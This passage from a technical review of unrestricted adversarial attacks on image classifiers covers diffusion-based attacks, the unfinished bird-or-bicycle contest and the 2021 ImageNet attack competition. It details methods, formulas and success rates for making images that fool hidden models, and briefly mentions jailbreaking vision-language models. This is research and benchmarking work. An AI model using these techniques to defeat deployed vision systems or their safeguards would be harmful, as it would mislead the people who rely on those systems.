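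In the second stage, the program attacks by making ten updates to z_T with momentum, keeping the latent within a fixed distance of its starting value. During the last ten denoising steps, it also shifts each noise estimate along the surrogate's gradient, as in guided sampling. The surrogate's input is an estimate of the clean latent, blended with the latent of the original photograph. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, the program averages the gradient over many variants of the picture. It makes these by mixing the final image with estimates from earlier steps, then randomly padding, resizing and brightening the result.

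APA has two main versions. APA-SG uses the skip gradient over 50 steps. APA-GC computes the real gradient over 10 steps with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest, so it uses less memory but takes longer. Images made using ResNet-50 fooled the nine other networks 75.3% of the time with APA-SG and 88.0% with APA-GC. Both versions' images were closer to the originals than ACA's, with an LPIPS of 0.25 for APA-SG and 0.23 for APA-GC.

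The gain in transfer came mainly from the averaging, the guidance at each step and the better gradient. Without averaging or guidance, the skip-gradient version reached 48.3%, less than ACA. Guidance alone raised this to 54.9%, averaging alone to 62.4%, and both together to 75.3%. Keeping the two aims apart seems to have mostly improved likeness.

To test for reward hacking, Jiang and colleagues merged the stages into one objective with a penalty for departing from the photograph. As they increased the penalty, the pictures became more like the originals but fooled fewer networks. The two-stage attack achieved better combinations of likeness and attack success, but there was still a trade-off because nothing in the second stage rewards likeness. Only the trained LoRA matrices and the limit on the latent keep the picture close to the original, and adding more guided steps still made the attack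 stronger and the images worse.

A third version, APA-GC-P, changes the caption's representation but not the latent. It transferred 62.1% of the time with an LPIPS of only 0.09, both better than ACA's results. By contrast, Chen, Chen and colleagues got poor transfer from captions. APA's first stage and its averaging, both absent from DiffAttack, may explain the difference.

### IDATA and the memory problem

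IDATA, which Pan and colleagues published in August 2026, makes the full gradient affordable in another way. If the program could recover each intermediate latent exactly from the next one, it would not need to store any of them. DDIM can't do this, because of the mismatched noise estimates described above. IDATA adapts a known solution that carries two copies of the latent, x and y, and updates them in turn:

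u_x = a · z_x + b · e(z_y)
u_y = a · z_y + b · e(u_x)

The noise schedule sets the constants a and b. The first line changes x using a noise estimate made from y, and the second changes y using one made from the new x. To go back, the program uses u_x, which it already has, to recompute e(u_x) and solve the second line for z_y. It then solves the first line for z_x. After each step it also mixes the copies slightly to keep them close, which is exactly reversible too. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and no longer grows with the number of steps.

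Pan and colleagues also use a wavelet transform to split the latent into a coarse part and a detail part, and they let the attack change only the coarse part. For two neighbouring values of 7 and 5, the coarse part is their average, 6, and the detail is 1, the amount by which each value differs from the average. Raising the average to 8 gives 9 and 7, so the contrast between the values stays the same. The loss combines the attack term with LPIPS, which directly penalises visible changes.

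In the paper's own test of the parts, adding the coarse-only rule to the reversible steps lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, although the paper presents the rule as an aid to transfer. The rule did keep the edited images closer to the originals, reducing LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138.

The next table gives the average success of five diffusion attacks on the ten networks other than the surrogate, from the comparison by Pan and colleagues. VENOM uses text to guide the image, and DiffAdvMAP is a 2025 attack that Pan and colleagues describe as working through latent-space mapping. Their published averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate, which the table leaves out.

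| Attack | ResNet-50 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | Swin-B (%) | Mixer-B (%) | FID, ResNet-50 | LPIPS, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | 55.6 | 36.1 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 80.2 | 0.169 |
| ACA | 60.5 | 36.7 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 76.6 | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9 | 34.6 | 61.2 | 53.1 | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9 | 36.4 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 60.2 | 0.136 |
| IDATA | 62.7 | 37.6 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 59.8 | 0.133 |

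IDATA leads in every column, but its success rate is less than two percentage points above the runner-up's. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, its lead depends on a single victim, Mixer-L, a larger version of the same network. Without Mixer-L, ACA would be ahead by 53.8% to 53.4%. The LPIPS lead is weak evidence that IDATA's images look better, because IDATA optimises that score directly and still beats DiffAdvMAP by only 0.003.

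The paper repeats the comparison on photographs of 200 bird species and on car models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA reached 84.0% on birds, DiffAdvMAP 82.9% and DiffAttack 82.0%, although the victim models already misclassified about a fifth of the unaltered birds. Species can differ in small details of plumage, which a diffusion model may redraw, so some edited birds may now look like another species. Pan and colleagues report no human labels to rule this out.

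Running time is harder to compare than memory, but the published settings allow a rough count of denoising steps during the attack itself. DiffAttack takes 5 steps in each of 30 rounds, or 150. IDATA takes 20 steps in each of 20 rounds, or 400, and runs the network twice per step. APA-SG takes 500 steps and APA-GC 100, and both must first train LoRA matrices for the photograph. All four need far more computation than a bounded attack, which makes one forward and one backward pass through a much smaller classifier in each round. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses no denoising steps. Like *Latent Magic*, it optimises the latent between Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, while a penalty discourages large pixel changes.

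### Which attack leads in late 2026

Each new attack performs best in the comparison in the paper that introduced it, and no published test includes all of them. The next table shows three comparisons, each with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Every entry is the average success on other networks, with LPIPS in brackets where the first two papers report it.

| Attack | Jiang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | *ScoreAdv* |
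|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 32.0% (0.15) | 40.9% (0.156) | 32.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 41.9% (0.40) | not tested | 36.9% |
| DiffAttack | not tested | 60.9% (0.137) | 45.6% |
| ACA | 59.5% (0.37) | 60.5% (0.378) | not tested |
| DiffAdvMAP | not tested | 60.9% (0.136) | not tested |
| ScoreAdv | not tested | not tested | 51.2% |
| IDATA | not tested | 62.7% (0.133) | not tested |
| APA-GC-P | 62.1% (0.09) | not tested | not tested |
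| APA-SG | 75.3% (0.25) | not tested | not tested |
| APA-GC | 88.0% (0.23) | not tested | not tested |

DiffAttack scores 60.9% in one test and 45.6% in another with the same surrogate, a gap far larger than the winning margins reported for new attacks. The 60.9% figure agrees with DiffAttack's own paper. *ScoreAdv* may have counted every attack as successful only when the model gave the chosen wrong answer. The tests also use different victim models, and even those with the same name behave differently. The Inception-v3 used by Pan and colleagues misclassified 19.5% of unaltered images, while the one used by Jiang and colleagues misclassified only 4.8%.

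ACA has almost the same success rate and LPIPS in the first two columns, so it allows an indirect comparison between them. APA-GC beat ACA by 28.5 points, and IDATA beat it by 2.2. On the four victims the two papers share (MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT-B and Swin-B), APA-GC averaged 82.6% and IDATA 66.2%, even though ACA did slightly better in IDATA's test than in APA's. APA-GC is therefore probably the strongest of these attacks in plain transfer, while IDATA keeps the picture closer to the original. APA-GC-P may rival IDATA on both measures, but settling that would require a test on the same victims.

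None of these scores shows that people would not notice the changes. Fazlija and colleagues hypothesised that diffusion attacks would do better than colour attacks, and had people rate images from DiffAttack and ACA.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Edited images can fool vision transformers even when the surrogate is a convolutional network. APA-GC images made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 75.6% of the time and Swin-B 63.8%, compared with at least 91.1% for the five convolutional victim models. DiffAttack fooled the two transformers 51.2% and 56.2% of the time. In the other direction, APA-GC images made against ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 75.4% of the time.

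Adversarial training changes the ranking of the attacks. Against an adversarially trained transformer, with ViT-B as the surrogate, ACA succeeded 51.1% of the time, APA-SG 45.6% and APA-GC 42.1%. APA-GC did best on ordinary networks but was the weakest of the three here, though it still raised the error rate about fivefold, from 8.4%.

These victim models differ from the vision systems of late 2026 because nearly all of them date from 2022 or earlier, and they choose from a fixed list of classes. The tables above include no vision-language models, which build on image encoders trained on much larger collections. However, Xu and colleagues published a diffusion attack on pre-trained vision-language models in 2024, and Jiang and colleagues extended APA to visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture.

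Much of the other research on vision-language models has a different goal. Alotaibi and Ahmed catalogue ten papers that combine these models with diffusion, and describe this work as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content it is trained to refuse. A picture can jailbreak a model that still names every object in it correctly, so jailbreak success rates don't measure how often a model misidentifies objects. The transfer rates on older classifiers also don't show how often an edited photograph of a fox would lead a current vision-language model to name another animal.

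## Google's bird-or-bicycle contest

In most of the papers described so far, the same researchers built the attack, chose the models it had to fool and decided what counted as success. A contest can split these jobs between rival teams and independent judges. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced such a contest on 13 September on behalf of a team from Google and OpenAI. Defenders would submit models that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would try to fool these models with any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, edited images, 3D renders and the output of generative models.

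The goal was a model that never makes a confident mistake. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose vision system assigns high confidence to the path being clear when someone is in the way.

### The task and the judges

The organisers wanted a task that people can do reliably on any image and that ordinary models already do perfectly on ordinary test images, so that any failure would be due to the attack. They also wanted a task that a hand-written program couldn't solve. Otherwise they would have had to define machine learning to exclude such programs, and they expected the best entries to be borderline cases under any definition.

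At least three judges would say whether each image contained a bird and, separately, whether it contained a bicycle. All of them had to be certain of the label. To answer "definitely yes", a judge also had to be confident that no other judge would answer "no". The object had to fill at least half the picture.

One doubtful worker was therefore enough to reject an image. A bird riding a bicycle would not count, and neither would an aerial view of a park. This strictness favoured the defenders, and Brown and Olsson wrote that they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for them. It also risked rejecting an image that had really broken a model. The organisers planned to publish every image with every worker's answers, and a review board would re-examine all rejected images before awarding the main prize. Defenders who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to the same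 board.

### Abstaining and the 80% rule

A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it could use any method to decide when to abstain. This made the goal more realistic, because a model did not have to guess when it detected something odd about an image. Abstaining on every adversarial image was acceptable, but a single confident mistake would break the defence.

A model that always abstains never makes a mistake, so the organisers also set a minimum standard on a private collection of clean images. Brown and colleagues worded this standard in three ways:

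- The model must reach 80% accuracy.
- The model may abstain on at most 20% of the images.
- The model must have perfect accuracy on 80% of the images.

A model that answers 810 of 1,000 images and gets 795 right meets the second requirement but fails the other two. The proposal was still a draft, and the organisers had asked for comments on the details. They kept the images private so that nobody could tune a model to them, and reserved the right to run further tests.

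The 80% rule still let a defender reject almost anything unusual, but the model had to label most ordinary photographs, and attackers could submit those too. If a model confidently mislabels one ordinary photograph in 10,000, an attacker who tries 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Brown and colleagues counted this kind of guessing and checking as a legitimate attack.

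### Access, time and money

Attackers would have white-box access to every defence and to its training code. The organisers wanted models that make no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes are hard to find, so they barred deliberately obscure code and required each model to process at least one image a minute on a single graphics card of a specified type.

Unlike an earlier contest in 2017, which had a fixed end date, this one would continue indefinitely. The organisers would release new attacks every week and new defences every few weeks so that each side could respond to the other. To win, a defence had to survive for 90 days after the organisers or its own team had put a bounty on it, which gave attackers time and an incentive to study it. Each new defence also had to withstand every adversarial image that attackers had already submitted.

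The organisers split the prize pool in half to attract both attackers and defenders, but the proposal did not set the pool's size. One half would go to the first defence to last 90 days. The other half would pay for smaller prizes for breaking defences, and teams that broke the same one in the same week would share the prize. The organisers could not afford a bounty on every defence, so they planned to choose those with some chance of winning. A team they passed over could pay for its own bounty and would get the money back if nobody broke its defence.

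Each team was limited to 10 attacks a day because people had to judge every image. With three workers per image, even one team could require 30 sets of answers a day. The cap barely limited the search for attacks, since an attacker with a copy of the model could test any number of images on their own computer and submit only the ones that worked.

### Three fixed attacks

Before opening the contest to attackers, the organisers held a warm-up to test their software and check that the task was solvable. They ran the same three published attacks on every submitted model, and each attack searched for images that fooled that particular model.

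The first was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the gradient from the model's scores without using its weights. It draws a random direction u, in which every colour value goes either up or down, and compares the loss J on both sides of the image:

ĝ = [ J(x + σu) − J(x − σu) ] / 2σ · u

Here σ is a small step. If σ is 0.01 and the two losses are 0.52 and 0.50, the estimated slope in that direction is 1. The attack averages the estimates from many random directions, then changes the image to raise the loss while staying within an l∞ limit.

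The boundary attack needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. It therefore travels along the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to the other. The warm-up used this attack with an l2 budget.

The third attack was the grid search over rotations and shifts by Engstrom and colleagues. It was the only one of the three with no limit on how much it could change the pixels.

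The warm-up used 1,000 images each for SPSA and the spatial grid, but only 100 for the boundary attack. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the scoreboard. The scoreboard's figures are all for 80% coverage, meaning that a model could leave out the 20% of images it was least confident about. The organisers also tested "corruptions", which are ordinary faults such as blur and noise.

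| Model and date | Clean (%) | Corruptions (%) | Spatial grid (%) | SPSA (%) | Boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle images, October 2018 | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

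The first two models are Google's undefended baselines. The ImageNet baseline almost always failed under the two bounded attacks but kept 92.2% accuracy under the spatial grid, whereas the ImageNet network tested by Engstrom and colleagues kept only 31.42% under their grid search. The tests differed in several ways. Choosing between a bird and a bicycle is much easier than choosing among a thousand classes, and the baseline could skip its least confident answers.

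The results were the opposite in a parallel warm-up on two classes of MNIST digits. Google's adversarially trained baseline scored 19.6% under SPSA and zero under the other two attacks, and the scoreboard lists no outside entries among the leading models for that task.

### The two entries that beat the baselines

The January entry used a version of TRADES adapted to spatial changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived the method by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts. Some images are wrong even without an attack. Others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change can push them across it. For two classes, with y = +1 for a bird and −1 for a bicycle, and a score f(x) that is positive when the model answers "bird", the training objective is:

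minimise the average of φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) over all x′ within the budget of x

The loss φ is small when its input is large and positive, so the first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards giving x and its altered version x′ the same answer. Lowering λ puts more weight on the second term.

TRADESv2 failed on none of the SPSA images but on 5% of the boundary images. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues published, the boundary attack had given bicycles obvious features of birds and birds obvious features of bicycles, although the model still classified these pictures correctly. Human judges in the full contest might have rejected some of them as ambiguous, but the warm-up had no judges.

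Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the December entry. Uesato was also the first author of the paper from which the organisers took the SPSA attack. The entry is named after the local linearity regulariser, a training method from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). The method addresses a known problem with adversarial training, in which a network learns to defeat the attack's search without becoming robust. The loss around each image becomes so jagged that the gradient no longer points towards the changes that would fool the network.

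To prevent this, Qin and colleagues measure how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

If the loss at x is 0.2 and the gradient predicts that a change δ will add 0.3, the predicted loss is 0.5. If the loss instead rises to 1.5, the departure is 1.0. Training penalises the largest departure found, along with the size of the increase that the gradient predicts there. On CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained with a two-step attack had 0% accuracy under the researchers' strongest attack, while one trained with the linearity penalty, also using two steps, had 44.5%.

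### What a perfect score was worth

The warm-up shows that a model can withstand all three attacks on this task without losing accuracy on clean images, and researchers needed only 15 months to build one. That was progress on the baselines, but a weak test of the contest's goal. Even under the boundary attack alone, a model that made no errors on 100 images could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and the full contest allowed no failures.

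A defender can also exploit weaknesses in fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues completely stopped both bounded attacks with a few lines of code, which added a little random noise to each image and replaced the model's scores with 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. The noise shifted the decision boundary slightly each time, so the boundary attack could not follow it. The rounded scores were usually identical on both sides of the image, so SPSA measured a slope of zero. An attacker who knew about either trick could have adapted, but the warm-up's attacks were fixed. The spatial grid attack was unaffected because it tries every combination.

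There is no evidence that Qin and Uesato relied on such a trick, and the linearity method was designed to avoid misleading gradients. Their code is public, unlike TRADESv2's. But even researchers who attack their own defences often miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tested them with attacks adapted to the defence. Nicholas Carlini also helped organise the contest.

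Results on ImageNet are another reason for caution. A network that Qin and colleagues trained with the linearity penalty kept 47% accuracy under a strong white-box attack with a budget of 4/255. Another such network kept 6.1% under a budget of 16/255, and its accuracy on clean images was only 51.2%. Qin and colleagues suspected that the larger budget was unreasonable, because the altered images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes. The results show how much accuracy the same training method can lose under a stronger attack on a harder task, but they don't predict how the contest entry would have done, because these networks had a thousand classes and could not abstain.

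The warm-up also left out most of the kinds of images that made the contest unrestricted, such as recoloured pictures, generated pictures and new photographs of unusual birds. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many entries would do well against the warm-up's three attacks without resisting others, and gave this as a reason for holding the full contest.

### The contest that did not follow

The organisers had promised to open the second phase once somebody conclusively beat the warm-up. In April 2020 they wrote on the project's front page that Qin and her colleagues claimed to have done so and that an advisory board was checking the entry. They added that they were preparing to launch the full contest. The page still carried that notice in November 2025. As of December 2025, Brown and colleagues' published code had not changed since 17 September 2020.

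The project's instructions still link to Google's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the repository is now under the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy lists Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's organisers, as an investigator for a grant to study adversarial robustness at Berkeley. Her role connects the two organisations but doesn't explain what happened to the contest.

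There is no public evidence that the second phase began. No results, bounties or prizes have come to light, and the organisers are not known to have explained the delay or reported the outcome of the board's check.

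## The 2021 ImageNet competition

Chen and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a second contest in early 2021, and this one produced a winner. There were no defenders. Entrants altered ImageNet photographs to fool models that the organisers had chosen and kept hidden. The organisers wanted to encourage attacks that make large, visible changes, but the winning team added pixel noise and kept it as weak as it could for each photograph.

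### Stages and hidden models

The organisers took 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of which the victim models classified correctly, and divided the 15,000 images equally between three stages. The victims in the first stage were the convolutional networks EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v4. The second stage lasted seven days and used three larger models, EfficientNet-L2, ResNeSt-269 and the vision transformer ViT-Large. As a mild defence, the organisers padded and blurred each image before the models classified it.

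A formula scored the entries in both stages. The ten teams with the best second-stage scores reached the final, along with ten that experts picked from the lower-scoring teams. Finalists submitted their attack programs, and the organisers ran them on the last 5,000 photographs, which they had kept private.

Entrants had no access to the victim models, but they could see how their attacks scored. According to Tianchi's contest page, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, each team could submit five times a day between 22 January and 1 April, and the leaderboard updated every hour. A team could therefore try several methods and keep the one that scored best. The first prize was $20,000, from a pool of $100,000. *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) lists a second track, for white-box attacks on defended models.

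Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, by the winners Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), gives the number of teams as 1,559, which probably includes teams that registered but never submitted.

### Scoring by machine

The formula for the first two stages multiplies three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

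score = 100 · A · F · P
F = √(1 − min(FID, 200) / 200)
P = √(1 − 2 · (LPIPS − 0.2))

A is the attack success rate. F falls as the altered images, taken as a set, become less like the originals. P falls as each image becomes less like its own original, as measured by LPIPS. The program clips LPIPS to between 0.2 and 0.7 before computing P, so a change with an LPIPS below 0.2 does not lower P.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of the images, with an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3. Then F is √0.75, or 0.866, and P is √0.8, or 0.894, so the score is 62.0. If stronger changes to the images raise the success rate to 90% and LPIPS to 0.4 but leave FID the same, P drops to 0.775 and the score drops to 60.4.

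### Scoring by people

In the final, five people compared each altered image with its original. They first judged whether the meaning had changed, and the majority decided. They also rated the image quality on five levels, and the organisers averaged the ratings. The final score is a sum over the images that fooled the victim model:

final score = Σ m · q / 5

Here m is 1 if the meaning is unchanged and 0 if it is not, and q is the average quality rating. An image earns 0.8 points if it fools the model, four of the five people say its meaning is unchanged, and the quality ratings are 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4. A perfect entry would earn 5,000 points.

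Chen and colleagues' printed quality scale runs from level 1, the best, where the altered image is basically the same as the original, to level 5, very poor, where the object is barely recognisable. With this scale, the formula would give the most points to the worst images. The scale is probably printed in reverse, because Chen and colleagues attribute the runner-up's place to the good visual quality of its images, and Liu and colleagues treat a higher average as better.

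| Team | Stage 1 success (%) | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 success (%) | Stage 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96 | 81.98 | 82.76 | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08 | 42.40 | 76.04 | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78 | 84.69 | 76.6 | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14 | 87.80 | 80.0 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26 | 71.17 | 80.0 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

The text of the competition paper gives final scores for three of these teams that are five times those in the table: 10,567.8 for GoodAdv, 9,081.6 for Advers and 9,026.2 for fangzheng00. These teams' accounts seem to leave out the division by 5, which doesn't affect the ranking.

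The published figures also show how much image quality mattered. Advers fooled the victim model with 95.48% of its final images, the second-highest rate in the contest, but its score works out to an average quality of 1.9 out of 5. The winner averaged 2.85, which implies a success rate of about 77.5%. These averages count images whose meaning had changed as zero, so the other images were rated somewhat higher. The winner's average was still slightly below the middle level, "so so", and people could evidently see much of its noise.

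### Three ways to make noise transfer

Because the target models were hidden, every team had to build its images against surrogate models. An attack can fit its surrogate too closely to work well on other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and tested the images on Inception-v4. A single gradient step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. Taking many small steps raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 100% but lowered the rate on Inception-v4 to 22.8%.

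Their remedy was momentum, the running total of gradients that several diffusion attacks later borrowed:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁
x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops rounds with large gradients from dominating the total, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Suppose μ is 1 and the rescaled gradients for one colour value are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1 in three successive rounds. The third step would lower the value without momentum, but the running total is still 0.5, so the value goes up again. This reduces the influence of a brief reversal that may be peculiar to the surrogate. Momentum kept the success rate on the surrogate at 100% and raised it on Inception-v4 to 48.8%. The method also won both attack categories of the bounded contest that Google Brain held in 2017, which Kurakin, Goodfellow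 and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image, with a set probability, before each gradient calculation. The noise then has to work on many versions of the image instead of just one. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), combining this with momentum raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0% against leading defences and baselines from the 2017 contest.

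Translation invariance applies the same idea to small shifts. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended models rely on different parts of an image from ordinary ones, so noise that depends on exactly where the surrogate looks will often fail against them. They wanted noise that raises the average loss over many shifted copies of the image:

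maximise Σ w_ij · L(T_ij(x), y)

T_ij shifts the image by i pixels one way and j pixels the other, and w_ij is the weight of that copy. With shifts of up to two pixels in each direction there are 25 copies, and a separate gradient for each would take 25 times as long. But if a small shift barely affects the network, the gradients of the copies are almost the same apart from the shift. The program can then compute one gradient and average it over neighbouring pixels, using the weights as a 5 × 5 kernel W:

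x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(W ∗ ∇L(x_t))

If three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 4, −1 and 4, an equal-weight average gives the middle one 2.33, so it moves up with its neighbours instead of down. This makes the noise smoother and patchier. The shortcut is approximate because networks are not fully stable under shifts. Dong, Pang and colleagues used shifts of at most ten pixels, and their best attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

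All three techniques leave the attack bounded, because the program can still cut the noise back to its limit after every step. Most teams also averaged the outputs of several surrogates, since an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another.

### The five leading attacks

AdvRandom, the winning team, combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance, and added a way to choose the noise limit for each image. It used one group of eight networks to build the noise and another group of eight to check it:

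1. Build noise that changes no colour value by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale.
2. Show the altered image to the checking group.
3. If these networks together still give the correct class a probability of 1% or more, increase the limit to the next of 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64, and try again.
4. Stop when the probability falls below 1%, or at 64.

The checking group works like a validation set, the data a researcher holds back from training to test a model. If the attack used the same networks to make and check the noise, the noise could pass while it was still too weak to fool other networks. Liu and colleagues later tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with limits of up to 20. It raised transfer to another network to 69.4%, from 63.9% with the best-scoring fixed limit, even though the successful images had less noise by their measure.

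GoodAdv, the runner-up, used a Fourier transform to alter images instead of adding noise directly to their pixels. The transform rewrites a photograph as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry light and shade to fine ones that carry texture. The team multiplied the strength of each wave by its own weight, transformed the result back into an image, and adjusted the weights to fool the surrogate. They made the fine waves change fastest, arguing that human eyes are less sensitive to them. All three colour channels shared the same weights, which limited colour shifts.

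Two members of GoodAdv also published a different attack based on the contest. In this attack, a network compresses the fine detail of a photograph into a latent, and the attacker changes that latent within a limit. *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE* (Xiang, Liu and Zheng, 2021) reports success rates between 91.0% and 99.9%, but only in white-box tests, so these results don't show how well the attack would have worked against hidden models.

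DemiguiseWoo, in third place, penalised LPIPS and the squared pixel error while raising the surrogates' loss. Its lead author had used an LPIPS penalty in an earlier attack. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that pixel norms treat every pixel as independent and so allow fine-grained noise that people easily spot. GoodAdv seems to have reasoned the opposite way, since it moved its changes into fine detail to hide them. The two views may be compatible, because GoodAdv rescaled waves already in the photograph and could not add new ones, whereas added noise can put grain into a picture that had none.

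DemiguiseWoo's published settings imply a pixel limit, although it described its changes as unrestricted. The attack took 45 steps of 0.36 and 5 of 0.072, and each step changed a colour value by at most the step size, so no value could change by more than 16.56 in total. That is about twice the usual limit of 8 and far below the winner's maximum of 64.

Advers allowed changes of up to 32. It used input diversity and translation invariance but dropped momentum, because momentum made the noise more visible. Its own addition was to average the gradient over nine randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which cancels some of the randomness. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that averaging over eleven copies raised transfer from 60.2% to 69.3% without momentum and from 76.1% to 82.1% with it. The team therefore gave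 up a good deal of transfer for better-looking images, which still received poor quality ratings. The same paper notes that larger smoothing kernels also make noise more visible.

The fifth team, fangzheng00, set the limit at 16 and used all three techniques. It also rotated the image by up to 30° either way before each gradient calculation, and ran 100 rounds against eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. The sixth-placed team also used input diversity and translation invariance, as Zhang explains in *CVPR2021 Competition Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. Of the top five attacks, only GoodAdv's had no explicit or implied limit on pixel changes.

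### Why noise won

The scoring probably favoured bounded noise. Advers tried many methods in the first stage and chose l∞ noise because it got a higher machine score. FID and LPIPS both compare the altered images with the originals, so an attacker who recolours a car or redraws its background may lose points even if the result looks natural. Xiang and colleagues scored ordinary projected gradient descent with a budget of 8 on similar scales, and it kept at least 97.5% of the marks for FID and 99.7% for LPIPS on all five networks.

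However, noise that transfers well loses many more marks. In the same tests, noise made with input diversity kept only 84–86% of the FID marks and 88–90% of the LPIPS marks, so multiplying the two would reduce the score by about a quarter. Noise also doesn't always get a higher F · P than colour attacks. With the FID and LPIPS figures from *ScoreAdv*, F · P is about 0.77 for cAdv, 0.73 for projected gradient descent and 0.67 for Natural Color Fool. These comparisons are rough because that paper used fewer images and its LPIPS settings may differ.

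Human judges, not the formula, decided the final. GoodAdv had the second-lowest machine score of the five teams in stage 2, but the judges moved it up to second place, so the formula may have eliminated similar attacks before the judges saw them. The judges still put AdvRandom first, and their instructions may have helped it. Like the formula, they compared each image with its original, so a clean but recoloured car could lose points that one with faint noise would keep. Google's judges would have seen no original and would only have had to recognise the object. The 2021 rules allowed large changes, but both rounds of scoring gave attackers a reason to avoid them.

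Noise had another advantage because the competition hid the target models, so attacks had to transfer from other models. Researchers had spent years improving the transfer of bounded noise, partly through the 2017 contest, while most unrestricted attacks were still white-box methods. Liu and colleagues tested two of them on an ordinary network that the attacks had not used as a surrogate. ReColorAdv fooled it 9.1% of the time. A style attack, which changes the average and spread of an image's internal features and then decodes them into a new picture, fooled it 12.4% of the time. When they added momentum, input diversity and their adaptive limit to the style attack, its transfer rate rose to 58.3%. Much of the gap in transfer between noise and unrestricted attacks therefore came from techniques that researchers had first developed for bounded noise.

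The choice of victim models probably mattered too. Chen and colleagues promised to turn the collected attacks into a benchmark for defended models. Liu and colleagues built a small benchmark with ten networks, and three of its rows show how the best attack depends on the victim. The figures are the models' accuracy after each attack.

| Victim model | Clean (%) | Adaptive noise (%) | Adaptive style attack (%) |
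|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 78.7 | 47.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 99.5 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Swin-L, a transformer | 99.1 | 66.6 | 61.8 |

Noise hardly affected the adversarially trained network, while the style attack removed about 32 points of accuracy. On EfficientNet-L2, noise did more damage than the style attack. EfficientNet-L2 was among the victim models in the contest's second stage, and Chen and colleagues mention only padding and blurring as defences in the first two stages. The style attack might have had a much better chance if the organisers had used adversarially trained victim models, provided that people still recognised its images. Liu and colleagues support the claim that people would recognise them with example pictures, not human labels.

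## Whether people notice the changes

Researchers choose which example pictures to print, so a paper's pictures are weak evidence of how an attack's images usually look. Human ratings are better evidence, but in *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) complained that few papers on unrestricted attacks had collected any. A year later, Fazlija and colleagues published SCOOTER, the largest human study of these attacks so far, and named the papers they had in mind. The paper on the hue shift did not assess image quality, and those on ColorFool, AdvDiffuser and ACA relied on automatic scores. The papers on cAdv, AdvDiff and the GAN search of Song and colleagues used human raters.

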